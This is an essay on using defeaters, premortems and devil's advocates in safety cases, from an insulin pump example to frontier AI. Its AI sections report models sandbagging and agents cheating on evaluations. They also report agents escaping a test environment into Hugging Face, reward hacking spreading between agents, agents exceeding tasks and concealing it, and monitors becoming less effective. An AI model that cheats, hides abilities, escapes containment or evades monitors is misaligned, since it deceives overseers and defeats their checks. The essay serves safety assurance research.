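In a premortem, the leader asks the team to imagine that its project has failed spectacularly, and everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of. Team members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique in 2007, describes a premortem for a military software project in which a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

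Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the research on premortems as thin. Collins points out that in a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein had cited the experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The difference matters for safety cases because a longer list of defeaters isn't necessarily a better one.

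In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing either its drawbacks alone or its pros and cons. This was not necessarily an improvement, because the plan may have been sound.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is the closest of these studies to safety engineering. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers at random to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The experiment was split evenly between premortems and brainstorming. Senior academics who didn't know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility.

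Premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and suggested better changes to the plan. The torpedo scenario came from a real project, so the judges could also check whether teams spotted the serious risks that the project had missed, and premortem teams did so more often. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on this research, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. The premortem was compared only with brainstorming, though, and a team that already uses hazard analysis and defeaters might gain much less.

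Teams can produce plenty of material this way. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that held premortems early in a year-long project. The teams identified an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 mitigations. All ten used the technique, so we can't tell from these numbers what they would have found without it.

### Rating evidence against rival explanations

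Intelligence analysts have a more elaborate procedure for resisting confirmation bias, called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how strongly each item supports or contradicts each explanation. Analysts are supposed to concentrate on the evidence against each explanation. An eliminative argument requires similar discipline because its author has to say what each piece of evidence rules out.

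In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested the procedure at MITRE, a US research organisation. They asked 24 employees to study the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark from friction, or a device planted by the gun captain. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the possible causes after each round. Half used the table, while the others filled it in only at the end.

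The researchers arranged the evidence so that the friction theory looked weak at first but was the best supported by the end. On average, both groups still preferred the ramming theory after the last round, and the table did not significantly reduce attachment to early impressions. Participants also tended to give more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence about it was 0.28 with the table and 0.36 without it, but the difference was not significant.

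When Cheikes and colleagues separated the participants by experience, they found a striking difference.

| Participants | With the table | Without the table |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an intelligence analyst | 0.193 (7 people) | 0.774 (5 people) |
| Experience as an intelligence analyst | 0.303 (5 people) | 0.176 (7 people) |

A lower correlation means less bias, so the table seems to have helped novices a great deal and professionals not at all. But the statistical test treated the novices' 108 ratings as independent, although 12 people gave nine each. Someone who is biased in one round is likely to be biased in the next, so the evidence for a benefit to novices is much weaker than the reported significance level of 0.001 implies.

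A later trial by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), reported in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts trained in the procedure with colleagues who used no particular method. The untrained group was slightly more accurate.

Participants in the MITRE experiment hardly ever read contrary evidence as favourable. They recognised that it counted against their preferred explanation but gave it too little weight. Something similar may have happened when the Nimrod's project team rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". If safety engineers behave the same way, making authors write down their doubts will not be enough, because the same authors then decide how much each doubt matters.

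### The two arrangements side by side

The table compares defeaters written by a case's own authors with a devil's advocate who reports separately. The last column shows whether researchers have measured each point, always on other tasks, or whether it rests on reasoning or the rules of a method.

| Point of comparison | Defeaters in the case | Separate devil's advocate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
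| Who raises the doubt | The authors, who may find it hard to contradict themselves | Someone with no argument to defend | Measured with quiz questions and group decisions |
| Knowledge of the system | Detailed, but with the same blind spots as the design team | Whatever the critic already knows or can learn in the time allowed | Inferred |
| Reward for finding fault | Fewer failures later, but more work and delay now | Credit for doing the job well, but friction with colleagues | Discomfort of critics measured; the rest inferred |
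| Effect of an unanswered doubt | Under Assurance 2.0, it leaves the top claim unsupported | None, unless the decision-maker acts on it | Rules of the method |
| Record | The doubt and its answer stay beside the claim | A report or the minutes of a meeting, which people may file separately | Inferred |

A design team's knowledge gives it a large advantage in finding detailed faults. In the CERN project, outsiders found relevant doubts too, but it took them about three months, and most critics will have much less time. An outsider is more useful when the fault is in something the whole team takes for granted.

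The strongest point in favour of defeaters seems to be the rule that an open one blocks the top claim, but the strength of that rule depends on who can close a defeater. If the case's authors can mark a defeater as addressed or accept it as a residual risk without anyone else's agreement, they can lift the block at any time. A separate critic's memo blocks nothing by itself, but if the critic works for a regulator that can refuse a licence, the project will stop until someone answers the memo.

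### A slow alarm

Suppose that the insulin pump from the first section has an alarm for blocked tubes. A blockage stops the insulin, so the patient's blood sugar could rise dangerously. The pump detects a blockage from the pressure that builds up as it goes on pushing insulin into the tube, and the alarm sounds once 2 units have collected there. The delay is therefore

delay = trapped insulin / delivery rate

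In tests at 1 unit an hour, the alarm sounds after two hours. The team considers anything up to four hours acceptable and writes that the pump detects blockages in time. But a small child might receive only 0.1 units an hour overnight, and at that rate the alarm would take 20 hours. (All these figures are invented.)

If the authors use defeaters, one of them has to ask what the tests could fail to show. An engineer who knows how the sensor works might well write "Unless the alarm is too slow at low delivery rates". A minute's calculation then sustains the defeater. The authors can make the alarm sound after 0.4 units, which cuts the delay at the lowest rate to four hours, or limit the claim to patients who receive at least 0.5 units an hour. Whichever they choose, an engineer who later wants to change the sensor can see why the threshold matters.

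The same process fails if the whole team pictures an adult patient, because nobody then thinks of low rates and the authors list other doubts under the claim. It can also fail after somebody has raised the right doubt. An author under pressure could accept the doubt as a residual risk on the grounds that parents usually check a child's blood sugar, and the software would then ignore it.

Suppose the manufacturer instead appoints a children's nurse as devil's advocate. The nurse may know nothing about pressure sensors but immediately thinks of low overnight rates, and writes a memo asking how long the alarm takes to sound for a child. If the person who approves the pump reads the memo and demands an answer, the team will do the calculation and find the problem. If the memo arrives the day before the approval meeting, the chair may thank the nurse and note that nobody has reported such a case.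 The safety case then remains unchanged, and an inspector who reads it two years later won't learn that the nurse raised the question.

### Token defeaters

The most obvious way to abuse written defeaters is to choose easy ones. The pump's authors could write "Unless the alarm's speaker is disconnected", refute it with a factory inspection record, and do the same for nine other faults that the factory already checks. The diagram would look self-critical but contain no doubt that worried anybody. Authors needn't be dishonest to do this. The people who tried to contradict their own quiz answers ended up supporting them.

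*Defeater Cards* treats the problem as one of missing records. Without a record of how people found and judged the defeaters, a company can game an audit and project false confidence. A completed set of cards would give an auditor that record, including the doubts people rejected, which can be as informative as those they accepted. If one engineer had produced all ten of the pump's defeaters from a factory checklist, an auditor would notice that nobody had asked a clinician, but couldn't learn from the cards what the clinician would have asked.

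More effort might also help. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends spending several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong, then answering questions about them. She calls this about as close to authentic dissent as an organisation can get without a dissenter. A serious eliminative argument or counter-case involves much the same work. However, neither of her two experiments tested such an exercise, and the lawyers' results are a reason for caution.

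A reviewer can check which defeaters led to a change in a claim, test or design. If the team refuted every defeater at the first attempt and changed nothing, the system may be excellent, or the team may have raised only doubts it could answer.

### Critics without influence

Separate critics have the opposite weakness, since they may raise serious doubts that nobody has to answer. They may also fail to raise any, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. A company that appoints a devil's advocate mainly to show that it has one is likely to choose somebody agreeable and give them too little time.

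Part of the remedy is to choose a critic who has real doubts. Most projects have one, perhaps a test engineer who argued for another design or a nurse who has seen a similar pump fail. Nemeth's experiments suggest that colleagues will take such a person more seriously than someone assigned the role. But a sincere critic may be wrong and unwilling to accept a good answer. Nemeth would reply that dissent makes the majority think more widely even when the dissenter is mistaken. That helps a group choosing between plans, but someone still has to decide when to end the discussion.

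A regulator can also require a written answer to every objection before it considers an application. This would give a separate critic much of the blocking power of a defeater, and create a record of each exchange, without changing the notation.

### "A brief, not a debate"

Some engineers dislike including criticism in the assurance case. Natarajan Shankar, a computer scientist at SRI, has remarked that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". A lawyer's brief presents one side's argument as clearly as possible and omits the drafts and internal disagreements behind it. An assessor likewise reads a safety case to learn why the system is safe. Hundreds of refuted defeaters, many about earlier versions of the design, could make that explanation hard to find.

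Bloomfield and colleagues, who designed Assurance 2.0, partly agree. They describe defeaters as more like critique or commentary than part of the logical argument, but they want to keep refuted ones for later readers. As a compromise, they let users hide defeaters from assessors, so the same file can serve as a brief or as a record of the debate.

A court can rely on one-sided legal briefs because the other side files one too. Most safety cases have no opponent, which weakens the comparison. If the authors remove their own doubts, the assessor has to rediscover them. Hiding defeaters also creates an awkward choice for a company reluctant to show a regulator its worst moments.

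Whether hiding defeaters does any harm depends mainly on who controls it. An assessor who can switch them on at any time loses nothing by starting with a diagram that omits them. That might be the better order, since people who read the listed defeaters first may find it harder to think of others. Hiding accepted residual risks is more harmful, because an assessor who can't see them is judging a system that looks safer than it is.

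### Assessors who write defeaters

Independent assessors could also write defeaters into the team's case. Bloomfield and colleagues say that evaluators may raise defeaters to get a fuller explanation or to check that they have understood part of the argument. *Defeater Cards* calls reviewing finished cases an overlooked use for defeaters. Assessors working this way would be free of the team's assumptions, and their defeaters would still come under the blocking rule and stay in the permanent record.

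Recording an objection in the case as a defeater works only if the assessor controls when it closes. If the case's authors can mark it as addressed, the assessor has no more power than a separate devil's advocate who writes a memo. But giving the assessor sole control could let one stubborn person hold up a project indefinitely, so both sides need to be able to appeal, most naturally to the regulator. Defeaters also have to be specific enough to answer. "I am not convinced" is a legitimate first reaction, but a project shouldn't have to stop for it unless the assessor can say what is missing.

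Nemeth's results suggest that a company shouldn't set its assessors a quota of defeaters. An assessor who has to produce 20 will soon be raising doubts they don't hold, and the case's authors will know it. Defeaters are more likely to be sincere when the assessor is free to raise none.

Leveson suggests that reviewers should try to show that a safety argument fails. In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) adopt this idea but warn that it invites a negative confirmation bias, in which the reviewer starts from the belief that the evidence is inadequate. They ask reviewers to judge both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is. For example, a reviewer might have a belief of 0.5 that a test is sufficient and 0.2 that it is insufficient, leaving 0.3 as uncertainty. Their formulas for combining these numbers did badly in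 Graydon and Holloway's tests, but a reviewer can make both judgements without them. Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the method with examples, which don't show whether it makes reviewers less biased.

For the insulin pump, the nurse would first read the top claim, the user's guide and the alarm test, and write down any doubts before looking at the authors' list. The question about children would then go into the diagram as a defeater against the claim that the pump detects blockages in time. The nurse doesn't have to know how the sensor works, because an engineer can do the calculation and add it to the subcase. If the engineer proposes to accept the 20-hour delay because parents usually check, the nurse can refuse to close the defeater, knowing how often parents sleep through the night.

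## Defeaters in safety cases for frontier AI

Anyone who writes a safety case for a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most advanced general-purpose models, faces more doubts and has fewer past failures to learn from than someone writing one for an insulin pump. The model has no single job and its developer may not know everything it can do, whereas the pump has one job and a children's nurse can describe the patients who will depend on it.

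A developer can make three kinds of safety argument. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm in question. A control argument is that the model can cause the harm, but safeguards will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model can cause the harm, but people can trust it not to. The inability argument is the natural one to try first, because testing what a model can do is easier than showing what it would choose to do.

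### Templates for autonomous systems

Adelard's engineers were already using defeaters for machine learning in 2021. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles, under contract to the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a sensor that uses machine learning, a safety monitor, and changes to the system over time. The team held two workshops on defeaters with defence staff and with outside experts from the United States and Germany.

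One of their patterns starts with a claim and a level of confidence in it, lists doubts which that level doesn't account for, such as a possibly wrong assumption, and ends with a revised level. They call calculating the revision a research topic and expect most users to make it in words. Once no remaining doubt is judged significant, confidence returns to its original level, as it does in the deductive view when a defeater is resolved.

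### A safety case for cyber misuse

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides the top claim into the claims that the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the second claim depends on a fast reaction. The developer promises to detect a new kind of attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and take the model offline within one more. Two defeaters threaten this seven-day limit:

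- Attackers may go unnoticed for weeks, as some have without any help from AI.
- Managers may keep a profitable model running when the emergency plan tells them to switch it off. A successful drill is weak evidence against this, because a drill costs the company little.

Under Assurance 2.0's rules, the seven-day claim and the top claim stay unsupported until the developer deals with both defeaters. If investigators sustain the defeaters, the developer could answer the first by making the model worse at novel attacks and retesting it. It could answer the second by having an independent authority oversee the shutdown decision.

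Accepting the remaining doubt as a residual risk is difficult because the developer would have to estimate how likely and how harmful an undetected novel attack is. The developer relied on detection because nobody can foresee such attacks. The paper suggests putting more weight on resilience, so that the argument depends less on predicting the attack.

This fragment of the case has seven components, and 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of what executives will do in an emergency.

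### Which doubt to investigate first

A complete case needs an answer to every defeater, but the order affects how soon a developer discovers that the case has failed. That matters most when the model is already in use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends starting with defeaters that attack the reasoning. Next come those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes could make work on the smaller doubts useless. The team ranks the rest with a score:

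score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and effort is the relative work of finding out whether it is true. All three run from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights. The two cyber defeaters score as follows, using invented values and setting every weight to 1.

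| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers don't switch the model off | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate detection first. But impact hardly affects the result, since leaving it out gives scores of 1.25 and 0.81. The formula also adds the chance that a doubt is true to the benefit of finding it false, although these are opposite outcomes. A probable but trivial doubt can therefore outrank an improbable one that would invalidate the case, unless the earlier steps have caught the serious one. Multiplying the chance that a doubt is true by the harm from discovering it late, then dividing by the effort, would avoid this. The first two steps are sensible without any arithmetic.

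### Three doubts about a missing capability

Suppose a developer claims that, for the next six months, nobody without hacking skills will be able to use its new model to break into a well-defended company network. The evidence is that the model failed all 12 attempts on a simulated network. This hypothetical test resembles a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy, which has had a security review and contains no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

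| Kind | Defeater | Evidence that could eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Unless later tools give the model the ability | Tests with the best available tools, repeated as better ones appear, and controls that stop users from adding others |
| Undermining | But the testers drew out less than the model can do | Tests with safeguards off, expert prompting and extra training, using methods that have recovered hidden abilities from other models |
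| Undercutting | Unless a model can fail this test and still break into real networks | Failures on easier tests too, many more attempts, and proof that a capable system can pass |

The rebutting defeater applies because the claim covers six months. The developer could limit the claim to today's tools, but whoever approves the release needs to know about the whole period of use. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't control which tools people attach to it, so testing alone won't eliminate the doubt.

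The argument may also fail if a developer reuses it for its next model, as Zero Energy shows. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. GPT-6 Astra then completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. An inability claim carried over from GPT-5.6 Sol would have been false of both successors.

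The undermining defeater concerns the quality of the testing. The testers may have given the model too little time, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. AISI removed the second problem by switching off the cyber safeguards, so its results don't describe the public versions.

Another possibility is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability in a test from holding back effort on safety work, and focuses on the second. Its researchers train models to find security flaws in code but not report the difficult ones, then try to recover what the models know. Developers could check their capability tests the same way. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, its failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. That evidence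 is stronger if the method does recover the known ability, but a new model might hide its abilities differently.

The undercutting defeater would remain even if the testing had been flawless. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five would fail 12 in a row about 7% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success.

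The test may also be too hard. Zero Energy has no planted route, so until some system got in, a failure could have meant that there was no way in. The later models' successes made GPT-5.6 Sol's failure better evidence of a lack of skill. But many company networks are easier targets, and a model that fails on a hardened network might still get into one of those. For an inability claim, developers learn more from failures on tests that are easier than the real task. A checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists choosing an unusually difficult test as an example of confirmation bias.

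### Evidence produced by AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write code, run tests and review the results. If a safety case relies on the agents' work, "But the agent cheated" is an undermining defeater.

Whether cheating overstates or understates the risk depends on the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model which exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill it lacks. For an inability argument, that mistake is on the safe side. Sometimes the cheating itself demonstrates the dangerous skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).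 But if the agent's job is to check a safety system for faults, cheating makes the system look safer than it is.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to InternetUA, the two highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

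Even the lowest rate matters in a large case. Suppose a case uses 200 pieces of evidence, each from a separate agent run. If agents cheat in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one agent cheated. At 18.6%, the developer should expect about 37 bad pieces of evidence. These figures assume that agents cheat as often on safety work as in Gray Swan's scenarios, which nobody has shown.

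Agents that work together aren't independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting cheats offered little protection, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. A developer who finds one false result should therefore recheck all work by agents that could have seen it.

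It is also hard to show that no agent cheated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) encourages evaluators to use automated tools to search transcripts of agents' work for cheating. In its own study, people confirmed every case of successful cheating that the tool found, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others. Having people check the flagged cases removes false alarms, but a safety case needs assurance about the cheating that the tool missed.

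*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses the misses by planting opportunities to cheat and using software to detect when an agent takes one. A developer could plant similar opportunities in real safety work to estimate how often its agents cheat, though an agent might ignore them and cheat in another way.

A further problem arises if the model also writes the defeaters, because a model that doesn't recognise a certain kind of security flaw may both miss it in the code and fail to list it as a doubt. Asking many copies of the model doesn't help. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, playing different expert roles, which estimated how likely each of the cyber template's eight defeaters was to be true. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and so evade testers'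 attempts to draw out their abilities through further training.

The estimates varied little over ten repetitions, which shows only that the model gives similar answers each time, although the paper treats this consistency as a strength. The panel had been better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 general questions with known outcomes, but that is weak evidence for trusting a model's opinion on whether models deceive their testers. A model from another company would be a better source of defeaters, and a person who lists defeaters before seeing the model's list would be better still.

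AI-written documents can also hide a lack of understanding. A good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this no longer follows. They propose that the decision-maker who approves a system write a short assurance case for the claim "my understanding is sufficient", backed by evidence that they can explain, predict and challenge the main argument. The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and look for a defeater whenever they feel uneasy. The team devised tests of understanding but hasn't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

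### When a settled doubt reopens

Control arguments often rely on a monitor, typically a second AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. An author might attach the defeater "Unless the agent can do harm without the monitor noticing", and refute it with a trial in which the monitor caught every planted attack.

That refutation may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the frontier models the institute tests. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. These findings are a reason to reopen the defeater whenever a newer model replaces the agent, and to keep it open until the trial is repeated, though they don't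 prove that any particular monitor has failed.

Real incidents support the underlying worry. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. The catalogue doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, but safety case authors can check whether their own monitor would have caught each case.

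Switching off a model after it has become too dangerous may be too late. Barrett and colleagues imagine a robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They raise three doubts about timing. The company may be slow to respond after detecting a problem, the model's abilities may grow while the safety case is still in force, and the agent's code may already be in products the company has shipped. Taking the agent offline would not fix robots already in customers' factories.

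### What developers and reviewers have published

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest public example of a developer listing its own defeaters. In it, the company argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Google says a model would need both basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and the company's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short.

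Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), praises Google for being unusually open about some of the possible defeaters. Google called these defeaters important but said the case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable. In Assurance 2.0, that leaves the defeaters open and the top claim unsupported.

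The reviewers added that Google had tested the model by itself, but in deployment it might have memory, tools and software that chains many small actions together. These could supply some of the awareness and stealth that the model lacks. The reviewers judged the test results moderate evidence that the model does badly on Google's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in deployment.

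The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that required no exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a scheming model would still have to get a harmful change past review. But the incidents show that ordinary oversight can let through a single disastrous change, which weakens Google's premise that only a top human-level deceiver could get one through.

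The reviewers used this material to build three counter-cases: one against relying on the tests, one against relying on human oversight, and one against relying on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation behind it. These disputes remain unresolved. Google could comment on a draft, but there was no second round in which it answered each objection.

The reviewers judged Google's safety case by Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Bloomfield, co-invented and that Google hadn't set out to follow. Some of their complaints, such as the one about the use of "or" in the argument, therefore carry less weight. Others would concern an assessor using any method. Google didn't define severe harm, say which employees would use the model and for what, or make clear whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy it.

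Other published work is also incomplete. The cyber template names eight defeaters and hints at answers to many of them, but as a template it resolves none. METR has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, including one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have borrowed from safety engineering, and builds a new case study from their theoretical "sketches". Companies that build products on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but Barrett and colleagues say developers don't currently provide one.

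Standards for cars and aircraft link the rigour required to the level of risk. When *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* appeared in early 2025, frontier AI had no such standards, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough. A year later, the reviewers of Google's case borrowed a severity scale from the car industry and wrote their own definition of severe harm.

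When listing defeaters is optional, openness can count against a developer, because a company that publishes its doubts gives critics more to work with. Google's list gave the reviewers material for one of their counter-cases, and they worried that publishing criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases at all. Requiring every developer to publish its defeaters and its answers to them would remove the disadvantage of being open.
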